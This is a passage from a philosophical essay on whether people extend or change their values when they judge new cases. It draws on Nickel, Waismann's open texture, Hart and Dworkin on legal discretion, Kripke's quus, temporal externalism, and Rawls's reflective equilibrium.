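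An earlier choice can also settle a later one that used to be open. Suppose Ruth has just chosen the face-recognising cameras over the keys that leave no record, so that w is between 1/3 and 1/2. The company then shows her a system that scores (1,0) and another that scores (0,3). She should choose the first only if w > 3/4, so she is now committed to the second, although a week earlier she could have chosen either. Whether someone is making up their mind or only applying what they already value can therefore depend on which cases they happen to have decided before.

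All this assumes that Ruth had no definite weight in mind when she began. If w had been 0.6 all along, her choices would have looked the same to us, but even the one between the keys and the cameras would have been settled in advance, and we would only have found out what she already valued.

### What counts as an old option

To compare two rankings, we also have to know which options were in the old one. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a woman who has never heard of turmeric. She isn't very keen on soup and prefers fish. Then she eats a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric. From then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish has turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues say that she has done more than extend her preferences, because fish used to rank above soup in every case and now it doesn't.

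But she still prefers fish to soup without turmeric. If her old options were fish and the kinds of soup she knew, every old comparison still holds, and she has added a new option, soup with turmeric, at the top. She has revised her ranking only if she used to prefer fish to *any* soup, including soups she could not have imagined.

I doubt that she did. Most people who say they would rather have fish than soup are stating a rule of thumb, and wouldn't be surprised by an exception. Cadilhac and colleagues model preferences in much this way, with agents that reason from general preferences that may have an unknown number of exceptions. I would therefore call the turmeric case an extension, unless the woman had made up her mind about soup in general.

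The surgeon, too, may have either extended a value or changed it, depending on what he opposed in 1950. If he opposed taking organs from any body with a beating heart, he had changed his view by 1970. But if he opposed taking them from living people, and had never asked himself whether a body could be dead while its heart was beating, he may not have changed his view at all.

If we describe options finely enough, we can describe any revision of a value as an extension. A man who has always kept his promises and now breaks one could say that he never had a view about promises made on a rainy Thursday. To avoid this, we should describe the old options as the person would have described them at the time. The man would have called them promises, without mentioning the day or the weather. This rules out cases like his, but it doesn't help much with the surgeon, who may never have needed to say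 whether he meant the living or everyone with a heartbeat.

### Ways in which values change

Nickel summarises a broader list of changes that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up in 1967. People may acquire or abandon a value. A value may be *redistributed*, so that different members of a society hold it. People may *rescale* their values, giving some more importance relative to others. They may *redeploy* a value by applying it to new things. Or they may *restandardise* it, changing the scale on which they measure how far something achieves it.

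Most of these changes could happen to Ruth without affecting her preference for the intercom over the guard:

| Kind of change | Example | Intercom over guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Ruth begins to care whether residents can have recordings of themselves deleted | Stays, because neither system records anyone |
| Abandonment | She stops caring about privacy, so w = 0 | Reverses |
| Redistribution | Her neighbours come to care about privacy as she does | Stays |
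| Rescaling | Her w rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | Stays, but would reverse if w fell below 1/3 |
| Redeployment | She judges face-recognising cameras by the weights she already used | Stays |
| Restandardisation | She becomes stricter about privacy and lowers the intercom's score from 3 to 2 | Reverses if w = 0.4, stays if w = 0.6 |

Only redeployment is plainly an extension of Ruth's values in the ordinary sense. When she comes to care about deleting recordings, she gains a standard she did not have before, and she will apply it to every camera system she sees. But her old ranking does not change, because both of her old options score the same on the new standard. So someone can extend their ranking by acquiring a new value.

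Some psychologists would deny that Ruth has acquired a new value. Van de Poel reports Shalom Schwartz's view that there are ten basic values, which are the same for everyone, and that only their relative importance can change. Ruth's concern about recordings would then have to be a mixture of values she already held, with different weights. A common list is useful for comparing people across countries, but it helps less in deciding whether Ruth's values have changed. Each of the ten has to be broad enough to cover whatever people come to care about, so a person could develop quite specific new standards that would not count as new values under the theory. Van de Poel himself takes a wider view of how values change in a society. He includes the arrival of new values, and changes in what an existing value means, how important it is and how many people hold it.

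### A teenager on the early Internet

Nickel calls it *emergent value change* when a substantial group of people adopt values for a new activity or context without displacing the values they held before. He contrasts this with *simple* change, in which most people in a society exchange one set of values for another, such as chastity and fidelity for sexual freedom. His main example of emergent change is Jones, a teenager in 1990s Sacramento who discovers that he can talk to people all over the world on the Internet. Jones enjoys the freedom and anonymity, and along with many others he develops a second life online with its own values, such as playful affiliation and open access.

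Nickel gives two reasons why Jones's new values did not displace any old ones. The first is that Jones was young and had few settled values that could conflict with the new ones. This fits the view of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom van de Poel cites, that people form most of their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. The second reason is that the Internet was a niche, somewhat insulated from the rest of Jones's life, so what he valued online did not have to fit with what he valued at home or at school.

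Jones extended his values rather than changed them, if the test is whether he displaced anything. He gave up no earlier stance, at least at first, and Nickel says that emergent change does not begin with any moral disruption within the person.

Jones's values probably did change by one of Ammann's marks of a genuine change, which is that he could have formed different ones. Nothing he is likely to have valued at home determined whether people should share things freely online. He could have decided that people should pay for what they download without misapplying any earlier value. Many other teenagers ended up with the same values as Jones, which may show that life on the early Internet pushed people toward those values, but it doesn't show that they would have been mistaken to form others.

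Whether Jones's standard changed depends on where his concern for open access came from. He might always have thought that friends should share their games, and then have come to treat strangers online as friends. In that case, he would have applied an old standard to new people without changing it. Or he might have learned to care about open access from the people he met, which would have added a new standard to his collection without changing the old ones. Nickel does not describe Jones's earlier values in enough detail for us to choose between these accounts.

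It can be just as hard to tell whether a standard has changed when the values of a whole society change. Melnyk (2021) discusses two ways to understand changing values in the transition to cleaner energy. In the first, based on Isaiah Berlin, older and younger generations hold conflicting values. In the second, based on Ronald Dworkin, people gradually reinterpret the values they share. Melnyk finds Berlin's approach too narrow and static. But if people can reinterpret a value indefinitely and still count as holding it, it is hard to say what would count as replacing it.

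I think Ammann's question is the most useful of the three for deciding whether Jones's values changed. The question about displacement gives the same answer for Jones as for the man who learns that a deep-sea animal feels pain. But the man only had to apply a value he already held, while Jones had to settle something that his values left open. Nickel, however, has a reason to speak of change. He chooses concepts that help explain controversies and other social events, and the values of people like Jones later influenced how others developed the technology, at least through the 2000s. We could not explain that influence by saying only that these teenagers had kept all their old values.

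Nickel also describes *differential value change*, in which groups within a society change in different ways. He argues that many African Americans and evangelicals did not make the move from chastity to sexual freedom usually associated with the sexual revolution. Black Americans had only recently, and tenuously, gained control over their reproduction after slavery. Technologies for limiting births, such as forced sterilisation and the Pill, then helped stigmatise Black fertility. Nickel admits that the values involved are hard to label precisely.

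To show that people's values can develop in more than one direction, we would need people who had the same values and knew the same facts, and who still came to different conclusions without making a mistake. The groups in these cases had different values and experiences to begin with, so each may have gone the only way that its values allowed. The same is true of social media users whose views drift apart, another of Nickel's examples, since he supposes that they start with moderately different values.

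### When separate contexts meet

Nickel leaves open whether emergent change happens in a person or in a context. We could say that Jones has adopted a value, or that he has adopted a value *for life online* and may hold a conflicting value elsewhere. If we say he holds it only online, he can very easily adopt it without displacing an earlier value, because he has none for a context he has only just entered.

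But contexts do not always stay separate. Nickel points out that many people now accept intensive surveillance by their employers at work but would not accept it at home. These views conflict when someone who firmly holds both starts working from home. She may have accepted monitoring at the office years ago without giving anything up, but now she has to abandon or limit one of the views. Extending a value may therefore lead to a revision much later, when the cause is no longer obvious.

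### The same ranking for different reasons

A person can also keep the same ranking while their reasons for it change. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who become vegetarians for their health, miss bacon at first, and gradually lose their taste for it. Such a person may choose beans over bacon throughout, so we can't detect the change by comparing only their choices. We could detect it if there were bacon that did no harm to health. A new vegetarian would then choose the bacon, while one who had lost the taste for it would still choose the beans.

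Something similar can happen with beliefs, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two people believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. One holds the two beliefs independently. The other believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. They make the same two predictions until they learn that the party will not support the subsidy. The first person still expects Smith to vote for it, but the second now expects her not to.

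Ruth could be like this too. Suppose her w rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over a year in which she sees no new security systems. She prefers the intercom to the guard at both weights, so her ranking stays the same. At the end of the year the company offers her the keys that leave no record and the face-recognising cameras. She chooses the keys, although she would have chosen the cameras a year earlier. By our definition she has only extended her ranking, but she had come to care more about privacy before she saw the new systems, and her choice revealed that change.

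One reply is that we should have included more options in Ruth's old ranking. If we had asked her a year ago about imaginary systems scoring (5,0) and (0,5), we would have noticed the change. A suitable pair of options would reveal any change in her weight, however small. For example, she would choose a system scoring (0,2) over one scoring (1,0) at a weight of 0.6, and would choose the other at 0.7. But this assumes Ruth already had a stance on the imaginary systems. A bounded agent has no stance on most of the options anyone could describe, and she may form one in order to answer our question.

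## Whether existing concepts already decide new cases

Ruth may have had no stance on face-recognising cameras until a company showed her some, but she had for years applied the word "private" to letters, bedrooms and medical records. Perhaps the word also applied to what the cameras would record, even if she had never thought about them, and she only had to work out what she was already committed to. If the word left the matter open, she had to decide for herself. Philosophers of language and law have argued since the 1940s about which of these happens, mostly using words such as "cat", "gold" and "vehicle".

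### Definitions that run out

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined checking whether there was a cat next door. He would look at the animal and perhaps stroke it until it purred. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, he could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle which is right. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists two of Waismann's other examples, a disappearing friend and radioactive gold. The second is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but gives off a new sort of radiation.

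Waismann called this feature of concepts *Porosität* (porosity) in German. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name, *open texture*. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

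Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. The use of "pink" and "heap" fluctuates, and people hesitate over quite ordinary examples. They can remove the hesitation by adopting a sharper rule, such as calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. The use of "gold" doesn't fluctuate like this, and chemists may agree about every sample they have ever met. But a sharper rule can't prevent every future doubt about the word, because whoever writes the rule would have to know where the doubt will come from.

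Shapiro and Roberts also quote an example about motherhood from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Medicine now allows different women to produce the egg, carry the foetus, and bring up the child. People used to assume that one woman did all three, adoption and stepmothers aside. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often shows itself when an assumption like this fails, as it did when ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Speakers can then decide the new case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

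Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of the three women is the real mother. That is sensible as a point about the word "mother", but a judge who must decide which of them will raise the child can't dismiss the question so easily. With new terms, the judge could describe the situation perfectly and still not know what to do.

In *Open texture clarified*, Vecht (2020) finds no consensus on how many words have open texture. Many philosophers exempt words for natural kinds. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so chemists could discover whether Waismann's radiating metal is gold. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami objects that Waismann fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. The objection seems fair for the giant cat, since we might only be ignorant of its biology.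 "Mother" is a better example because everyone can know exactly what each woman did and still not know which of them the word refers to.

### No vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into the philosophy of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a town bans vehicles from its park, the ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's toy car with an electric motor. Jackman (2020) mentions a similar case, an electric wheelchair, in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*.

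Hart thought that the lawmakers' aim was as incomplete as the word they used. They wanted peace in the park and were thinking of ordinary traffic, so they had not considered whether to give up a little peace for children with electric toy cars. When such a car turns up, officials have to choose between the competing interests, and their choice makes the original aim more definite. On this account, judges in unforeseen cases have *discretion*, meaning that the law limits their choice but does not determine it. The toy car case is closer than the giant cat case to the situation of someone who lacks an evaluative stance, since the lawmakers would still have to decide what they wanted even if a dictionary definition of "vehicle" covered the toy.

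Ronald Dworkin, who attacked Hart's theory from 1967 onwards, replied that judges can draw on more than rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a grandson had poisoned his grandfather to secure his inheritance under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin called this a *principle*. Unlike a rule, which either applies or doesn't, a principle has a weight that judges must balance against the weight of other principles. He held that judges should find the principles that best fit and justify the settled law as a whole, then apply them to the new case. In his view, this gives a right answer to nearly every hard case, even when good lawyers disagree and nobody can prove who is right.

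The wheelchair case fits Dworkin's view well. A town that built the park for everyone has already accepted a reason to let wheelchairs in, so it would be odd to say that officials merely chose to admit them. The toy car is harder for him to explain, because quiet and play are both reasons to have a park, and the town's earlier decisions may not show how much of one it would give up for the other. Ruth's old preference also left the weight of privacy undetermined. Dworkin would have to say that a fuller survey of what the town or Ruth accepts would determine these weights.

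When several sets of principles fit the past decisions well enough, he held that the judge should use the morally best one. This may well give a right answer, if there is a truth about which set is best. But it doesn't show that the community's values already contained that answer, since a community might have to change its values to reach it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, tells it with a pupil called Jones who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. A teacher asks him for 58 + 67, and we expect him to say 125. But a sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant *quus*, a function that works like this:

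- If x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about him makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. Jones may have told himself to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Kripke adds that even having thought of the whole addition table in advance would not help, because the sceptic could then ask how Jones had meant to apply it.

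If this doubt is justified, it affects familiar cases as much as new ones. Even for people who have condemned kicking dogs all their lives, the meaning of "cruel" would not settle whether the word applies to the next person who kicks one. The sociologist David Bloor comes close to accepting this, writing that "we create meaning as we move from case to case" and that only instinct, training, other people and similar influences stop us from going anywhere we like. Reinikainen's conclusion is milder. He thinks Kripke's argument refutes only the theory that, for a word to have meaning, it must be fixed whether the word applies in every logically possible case.

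He also points out that nobody outside philosophy hesitates over 58 + 67. People do hesitate over the electric toy car, and they can say why. The story of Jones therefore doesn't show that value words have special gaps in new cases. It does challenge the claim that past use alone contains an answer to every new case, because past use is finite and fits many rules.

### An aeroplane reaches the island

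In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described a less far-fetched kind of gap, involving islanders who have never seen a flying machine. When a B-52 bomber lands, they say that a silver bird has fallen from the sky, and they go on calling aeroplanes birds. If they had first found the bomber wrecked in the jungle, they would have called it a silver house and later concluded that some houses can fly.

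*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) retells the story of Edwin, an islander who uses the word "ave". Everything that flies on his island is a bird, and every bird there flies. Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. His use of the word fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well.

Suppose Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air. He immediately calls it an ave because it flies. Later it lands, and he discovers that it isn't alive. By then he is used to calling it an ave, so he concludes that some aves are not living things. Suppose instead that he first sees it on the ground. It is obviously not alive, so he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. In both cases he gives up an old belief but thinks he is using "ave" as he always has. He also goes on calling all the same island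 creatures aves, so the two outcomes differ only in whether he counts the aeroplane as one.

Taxonomists have been in much the same position. Around 1820 they named a zebra found in Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking one from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and gradually merge into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Collins (2011), in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, gives jade as another example. The Chinese word originally applied only to the mineral nephrite. In the eighteenth century people began to use it for jadeite as well, and both still count as jade even though mineralogists found a century later that they were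 different minerals.

### What the word meant before

Edwin's story leaves open whether "ave" already covered aeroplanes before he had seen one. Philosophers have given three answers, which have different consequences for values. The word "private" can illustrate these consequences, because wiretapping was a new case for it, much as the aeroplane was for "ave".

Before telephones, an outsider who wanted to overhear a conversation in someone's home usually had to enter the house or creep up to a window. People could therefore think of a private conversation as one that took place where nobody had intruded, or as one that no outsider heard, without having to choose. Wiretaps let outsiders listen without intruding, so the two ideas no longer gave the same answer. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court held that federal agents had not carried out a "search" under the Constitution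 when they tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines without entering his property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court held that agents had carried out a search when they used a listening device on the outside of a telephone booth.

One answer is that the word had a settled meaning all along. "Ave" either covered aeroplanes or excluded them, so Edwin misunderstands his own word on one of the two paths. Similarly, the meaning of "private" in 1900 already settled whether wiretapping a telephone call violated privacy. On this view, anyone who later reached the correct verdict discovered a value they already held, so their values didn't change.

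Collins defends something like this for words that name a thing with a nature of its own. He borrows an example from the legal theorist Michael Moore, in which a law lets doctors take organs only from dead donors. When the law passes, everyone considers people dead if their heart and lungs have stopped and they have lost consciousness. Doctors later learn to revive some people in that condition. Moore says the law never allowed anyone to take organs from them, because "dead" always referred to real death, whatever signs people used to recognise it. Collins makes a similar point about the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment. Few of the people who wrote it would have called flogging cruel, but they banned cruel punishments without listing them. They may therefore have meant to ban whatever really is cruel, even if they were wrong about what that included.

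This is convincing about a drowned man whom doctors can revive, but less so about Edwin. We would first have to know whether he was talking about birds or about flying things, and the example assumes that we can't learn this from anything about him or his island. Reinikainen objects that this answer commits us to words with a fixed answer for every possible case. That goes too far, since "ave" could have had a settled answer about aeroplanes without having one about everything else. The better objection is that someone who insists on a settled answer in Edwin's case can't point to anything that settled it.

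Another answer is that the word's meaning was indeterminate and then changed. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that a word can refer partially to each of two things. On this account, Edwin's "Some aves are tasty" was true before the aeroplane came, because it is true whether "aves" means birds or flying things. "Aves are found only on this island" was false on both readings. "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because it is true of birds but false of flying things. When Edwin meets the aeroplane, the word comes to refer fully to one of the two, so its meaning changes.

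On this view, someone in 1900 who called a letter in a locked drawer private said something true by both standards, but someone who said that tapping a telephone line invades privacy said something neither true nor false. When people later settled the question, they made their standard more definite, much as Clara did when she decided whether honesty forbids misleading hints. This changed the standard even if they kept all their earlier verdicts on letters and bedrooms.

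The remaining answer is *temporal externalism*, the view that what a word means at one time can depend partly on how people use it later. Jackman and Collins both defend it. On this view, whether "ave" covered aeroplanes before Edwin had seen any depends on whether he later counts them as aves.

Jackman limits when later use can settle what a word meant earlier. He calls a consistent way of using a word an *equilibrium*, and says that an equilibrium is *accessible* if it keeps enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and applications and no rival keeps significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" were both accessible to Edwin. On his view, if later use moves to an accessible equilibrium, the word had that meaning all along, but otherwise its meaning has changed. For example, English speakers once used "girl" for boys as well, and our present use doesn't show that they were wrong.

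According to temporal externalism, if people decide that a wiretap invades privacy, and that decision was accessible to them, it becomes true that "private" covered telephone calls in 1900, and the word hasn't changed its meaning. Yet they could have decided the opposite without making a mistake, which is Ammann's mark of a genuine change. On this view, someone can truthfully say "this is what I always meant by privacy" even though no amount of questioning could have drawn the answer out of them beforehand, so the truth of that remark would not be evidence of a latent value.

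### Objections to temporal externalism

Jackman denies that backwards causation is involved when events in 1823 affect what a naturalist meant in 1820, though most people find the idea strange. Someone who said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected spoke truly because of how people voted in 1996, but the votes did not change anything in 1995. The comparison is imperfect because the prediction already had a definite meaning in 1995 and only its truth depended on the voters, whereas Edwin's later use is supposed to affect what he said earlier. Jackman responds by distinguishing what is true at a time from what is *settled* at that time, meaning true whatever happens later. If Edwin's use in 1998 settles that "ave" means bird, then he already meant bird in 1987, but this was not yet settled.

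The view also seems to imply that we don't know what we mean. Jackman and Collins reply that many philosophers already accept this to some degree. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other speakers know the difference. If we can rely on living experts for knowledge we lack, they ask why we can't rely on future ones too. This reply should satisfy readers who accept that what we mean can depend on what other speakers know, which is all Jackman claims for it.

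Jessica Brown objected in 2000 that nobody defers to future speakers. If linguists in 1820 had predicted that people would later use "Grant's zebra" for several kinds of zebra, taxonomists of the time would have expected the name to change its meaning. They would not have doubted their own claim that Grant's zebras have striped feet.

In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) argues that whether an existing concept already decides a new case depends on why the use of the word changes. Some changes are *pragmatic* and give earlier speakers no reason to think they were wrong. For example, "zipper" was a brand name that became a general word because the brand sold so well. Other changes are *epistemic*, as when people stopped calling whales fish because they had learned something about whales. If Jackman learned that scientists would stop classifying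 some substance as a protein within three years, he would take it as a sign that the substance had never been one. He says temporal externalism concerns only epistemic changes.

The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't fully cover Edwin. He has a reason to remove the conflict between his beliefs about aves, but he keeps "flying thing" and drops "living thing" only because he happened to look up at the right moment. Jackman admits that more than one change would have been rational, but replies that any of them would have been an improvement. An earlier speaker may have good grounds for deferring to the improvement, but those grounds don't favour one improvement over another.

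Gary Ebbs raises a different objection. Future use will never make a word's meaning completely definite, because people may always meet another case that could go either way. Jackman accepts this in a 2020 paper but reinterprets the demand for definite meanings as a commitment. A man who tells his wife that he will pick up milk on the way home is committing himself to doing it, not predicting that he will. Jackman suggests that speakers similarly commit themselves to settling each doubtful case when they notice it, and to interpreting their earlier statements in line with the decision. He compares them to judges, who have to decide every case that comes to court even though nobody believes that past lawmakers foresaw them all.

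Reinikainen thinks this describes what people try to do but not what it would be to succeed. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, someone asks a friend to show the children a game. The friend teaches them to gamble with dice and is told, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The speaker may have ruled out gambling from the start, or she may have decided against it only now and be talking as though she always had. Reinikainen argues that if later speakers can make it true that a word meant something all along, it must also be possible for them to try and fail. Jackman can point to some failures, since a decision that lands on an inaccessible equilibrium doesn't count, and he allows that future speakers can misapply their own words. But when two options are equally accessible, whichever one the speakers adopt turns out to be what they always meant. It is hard to see what this adds to saying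 that the question was open and then people answered it.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* raises a further objection by asking why Edwin feels he has understood "ave" the same way throughout. Its explanation is that he must have an unconscious, unchanging belief about aves that guides him when he meets something new. Such a belief would have to include features of events that haven't happened, which is absurd. This objection is weaker than Reinikainen's. The order in which Edwin saw things explains his feeling without a hidden belief, because it made one answer so obvious that he never considered the other. Even if he had a standing belief, it could be as general as "aves are whatever we sensibly end up calling aves", which doesn't describe aeroplanes.

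Jussi Haukioja suggests that temporal externalism holds for a word if its users are already disposed to change how they use it when they learn how later speakers use it. Reinikainen replies that telling people about the future might create this disposition instead of revealing it.

### Whether chance can settle what is cruel

Collins also applies temporal externalism to moral words. American law allows the government to deport foreigners who commit certain crimes "involving moral turpitude", a phrase that no statute clearly defines. Courts have applied it to murder and perjury but not to unlicensed trading. Collins can imagine courts deciding either way about someone who illegally makes a film showing realistic killings of computer-generated people. He expects that, after either decision, people would take the phrase to have meant the same thing all along.

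But Collins assumes that how people use words affects only which wrong acts count as turpitude, not which acts are wrong. He also says that "justice" refers to whatever our eventual best theory of justice describes, and that theory wouldn't depend on how people first happened to encounter a new case. So even Collins gives chance a fairly small role in morality, since it affects only how wrong acts are classified in law.

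The concept of cruelty might not already settle whether a new kind of punishment is cruel. Suppose prisons punished people with a drug that causes a night of agony, does no physical damage, and erases all memory of the night. Without such drugs, people who suffer terribly usually remember it, so nobody has had to decide whether cruelty lies in the suffering itself or in what it does to the rest of a person's life. People in one village first learn of the drug when they hear a prisoner screaming at night. They call it cruel, and when they meet him cheerful and unharmed at breakfast, they conclude that a punishment can be cruel without leaving a trace. People in another village first meet him at breakfast and think the punishment mild. When they find out about the night, they conclude that even agony is not cruel if the victim loses nothing by it.

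The two villages correspond exactly to Edwin's two encounters with the aeroplane. But Edwin can learn about the other path without being troubled by it. If he had seen the aeroplane on the ground, he would have used "ave" for birds and said true things in a slightly different language. A woman from the second village can't so easily accept that she approves of the drug because she happened to arrive in the morning. When she called the punishment mild, she was saying that the prison could go on using it, not trying to follow her neighbours' habits of speech. The hour at which she met the prisoner is no reason for the prison to go on using it.

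One explanation of her unease is that there is a fact about what is cruel, and she may have missed it. But she could be uneasy without believing in such facts, because she uses "cruel" to give reasons for and against doing things, and she wants to still accept those reasons after learning where they came from. Coining new words wouldn't help her. The villagers could agree to speak of "remembered cruelty" and "forgotten cruelty" and still disagree about whether to use the drug.

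The history of wiretapping suggests that people do act on this kind of unease. The Court's first verdict stood for 39 years, but it did not become fixed as the use of "jade" for jadeite did. Louis Brandeis, who dissented in 1928, argued that governments would find subtler ways of invading privacy than breaking into houses, and that the Constitution ought to protect people against those too. Critics could keep making this argument because it was about what protection people should have, which could not be settled by how people customarily used words. This is only one case, and a society may never revisit other verdicts it reached by accident.

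Disagreement about values also limits how much temporal externalism can settle about them. If a community splits and each part develops a word in its own accessible way, Jackman holds that neither part is entitled to say what their common ancestors meant, and that the ancestors meant nothing definite by it. Such splits seldom last among zebra experts, but they often last among people who disagree about punishment or privacy. In those cases, temporal externalism leads to the same conclusion as the view that the word was indeterminate.

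Even after people who are uneasy about chance have corrected for it, more than one verdict may remain. The woman from the second village can listen to the next prisoner through the night and meet him again at breakfast, so that she has seen everything the first village saw. She still has to decide how much it matters that he has forgotten, and what she has always meant by "cruel" may not settle that question.

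## How reflective equilibrium handles a case with no prior judgment

The woman from the second village, whom we can call Ines, now knows all the facts about the drug but still has no settled view on whether it is cruel. Many moral philosophers would advise her to start from punishments on which she does have settled views, look for a principle that explains those views, and apply it to the drug. John Rawls described this method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has adjusted each to fit the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

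The idea of reflective equilibrium came from logic. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) quotes a passage in which Nelson Goodman argued that people give up a rule of logic when it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change. He admitted that this looks circular, but thought the resulting agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

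### From firm judgments to principles

Rawls begins with *considered judgments*, those a person makes when she knows enough, is calm, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. So Ines would leave out what she thought about flogging on the day a thief robbed her. Rawls also lets her discard judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence". Cath (2016) notes in *Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls wanted judgments that stay the same over time. Suppose Ines has four judgments left. She thinks flogging and starvation are cruel, and that a fine and a month in a dark cell are not.

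Next she looks for principles that would have led her to the same judgments if she had applied them. Rawls also wanted the principles to explain her judgments and extend them to other cases. Ines first tries the principle that a punishment is cruel if it spoils the rest of the prisoner's life. Then she thinks of guards torturing a condemned man an hour before his execution. He has almost no life left to spoil, but she is certain that this is cruel, so she changes the principle to cover any terrible suffering. Later she hears from former prisoners what a month in the dark was like. The new principle now implies that the dark cell is cruel, and this time she gives up her old judgment and keeps the principle.

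Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, since ideally it would include considering every plausible principle and every argument for it. He described even people's firmest convictions as "provisional fixed points".

### Narrow, wide and radical versions

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, Ines would look for principles that match her initial judgments and change those judgments only to smooth out small irregularities. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, described this version without endorsing it. They preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

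Daniels requires the background theories to have some independent support. Suppose Ines adopts the theory that a person's welfare is the sum of how each moment feels, but only because she thinks flogging is cruel. The theory then adds nothing to the support her judgment about flogging already gave her principle.

Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative version of reflective equilibrium from a radical one, which he defends. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and the strength of her initial commitments determines what she gives up. Knight reports in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) that DePaul remarks that "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, a person may end up with moral beliefs that have little connection to her first ones, as a convert to Marx or Nietzsche might, and experiences as well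 as arguments can properly change her mind. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women and so makes up for some of the limits of his upbringing. Ines's night outside the prison could count as such an experience.

### Two principles and one drug

Ines now has five firm judgments, and her principle about terrible suffering fits them all. But they also fit the principle that terrible suffering is cruel only if the prisoner does not fully recover, meaning that some injury, fear or memory remains. This slightly different principle fits the case of the man who dies an hour after his torture because he never recovers from it.

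| Punishment | Ines's judgment | Suffering principle | Recovery principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flogging | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| Starvation | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| Torture before an execution | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| A month in a dark cell | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| A fine | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| The drug | None | Cruel | Not cruel |

Each principle implies a verdict on the drug, but Ines doesn't have to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a principle may apply to cases a person has never judged, and that she can then form new judgments that agree or disagree with it. If Ines thinks about the prisoner's night and concludes that the drug is cruel, she has a reason to reject the recovery principle. If she has already chosen a principle on other grounds, she can adopt its verdict, but then her view of the drug is no extra evidence for the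 principle. In both cases she adds a judgment about the drug without revising any of her old ones.

Ines might have other grounds for choosing between the principles. The suffering principle is simpler, though it is not obvious why the truth about cruelty should be simple. If she holds the background theory that what matters is how a person's life goes as a whole, she has some reason to prefer the recovery principle. She may also remember an old judgment that she had overlooked. Suppose that years ago a guard punished a confused old prisoner by terrifying him every evening, and the man had always forgotten it by morning. If Ines still thinks this was cruel, only the suffering principle fits everything she believes, and the drug case was less open than it seemed.

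If she finds no such judgment, her purpose in using the method matters. Cath borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between using it to *describe* the conception of morality one already has and using it to *decide* what to believe. Rawls compared the descriptive task to writing a grammar for a language. Linguists can test a grammar on a sentence nobody has ever spoken, because native speakers can usually tell at once whether it is correct. If Ines reacted to the drug as quickly and firmly, we could take her reaction as a sign of a latent value. But she hesitates, and a complete description of her old judgments would include both principles, so she can only use the method to decide what to believe.

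### Whether hesitant judgments count

One judgment about the drug would be enough to decide between the two principles. But Ines would make it with hesitation, so under Rawls's rule she may discard it. She can't easily bring it back later, because he also wanted people to revise their judgments with "conviction and confidence". She also can't know whether she will still hold it next year, because she has only just formed it. The filter leaves her with only the five judgments that fit both principles, so she can't use them to choose between the two.

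Many people who face a new kind of case are unsure how to judge it. Mollaret and Goulon hesitated to call their patients dead, and Schwab seemed to change his mind. Anyone applying Rawls's filter in 1959 would have discarded much of what these doctors thought and kept the Arkansas court's confident view that a person who breathes is not dead, although the doctors knew far more about such patients than the court did.

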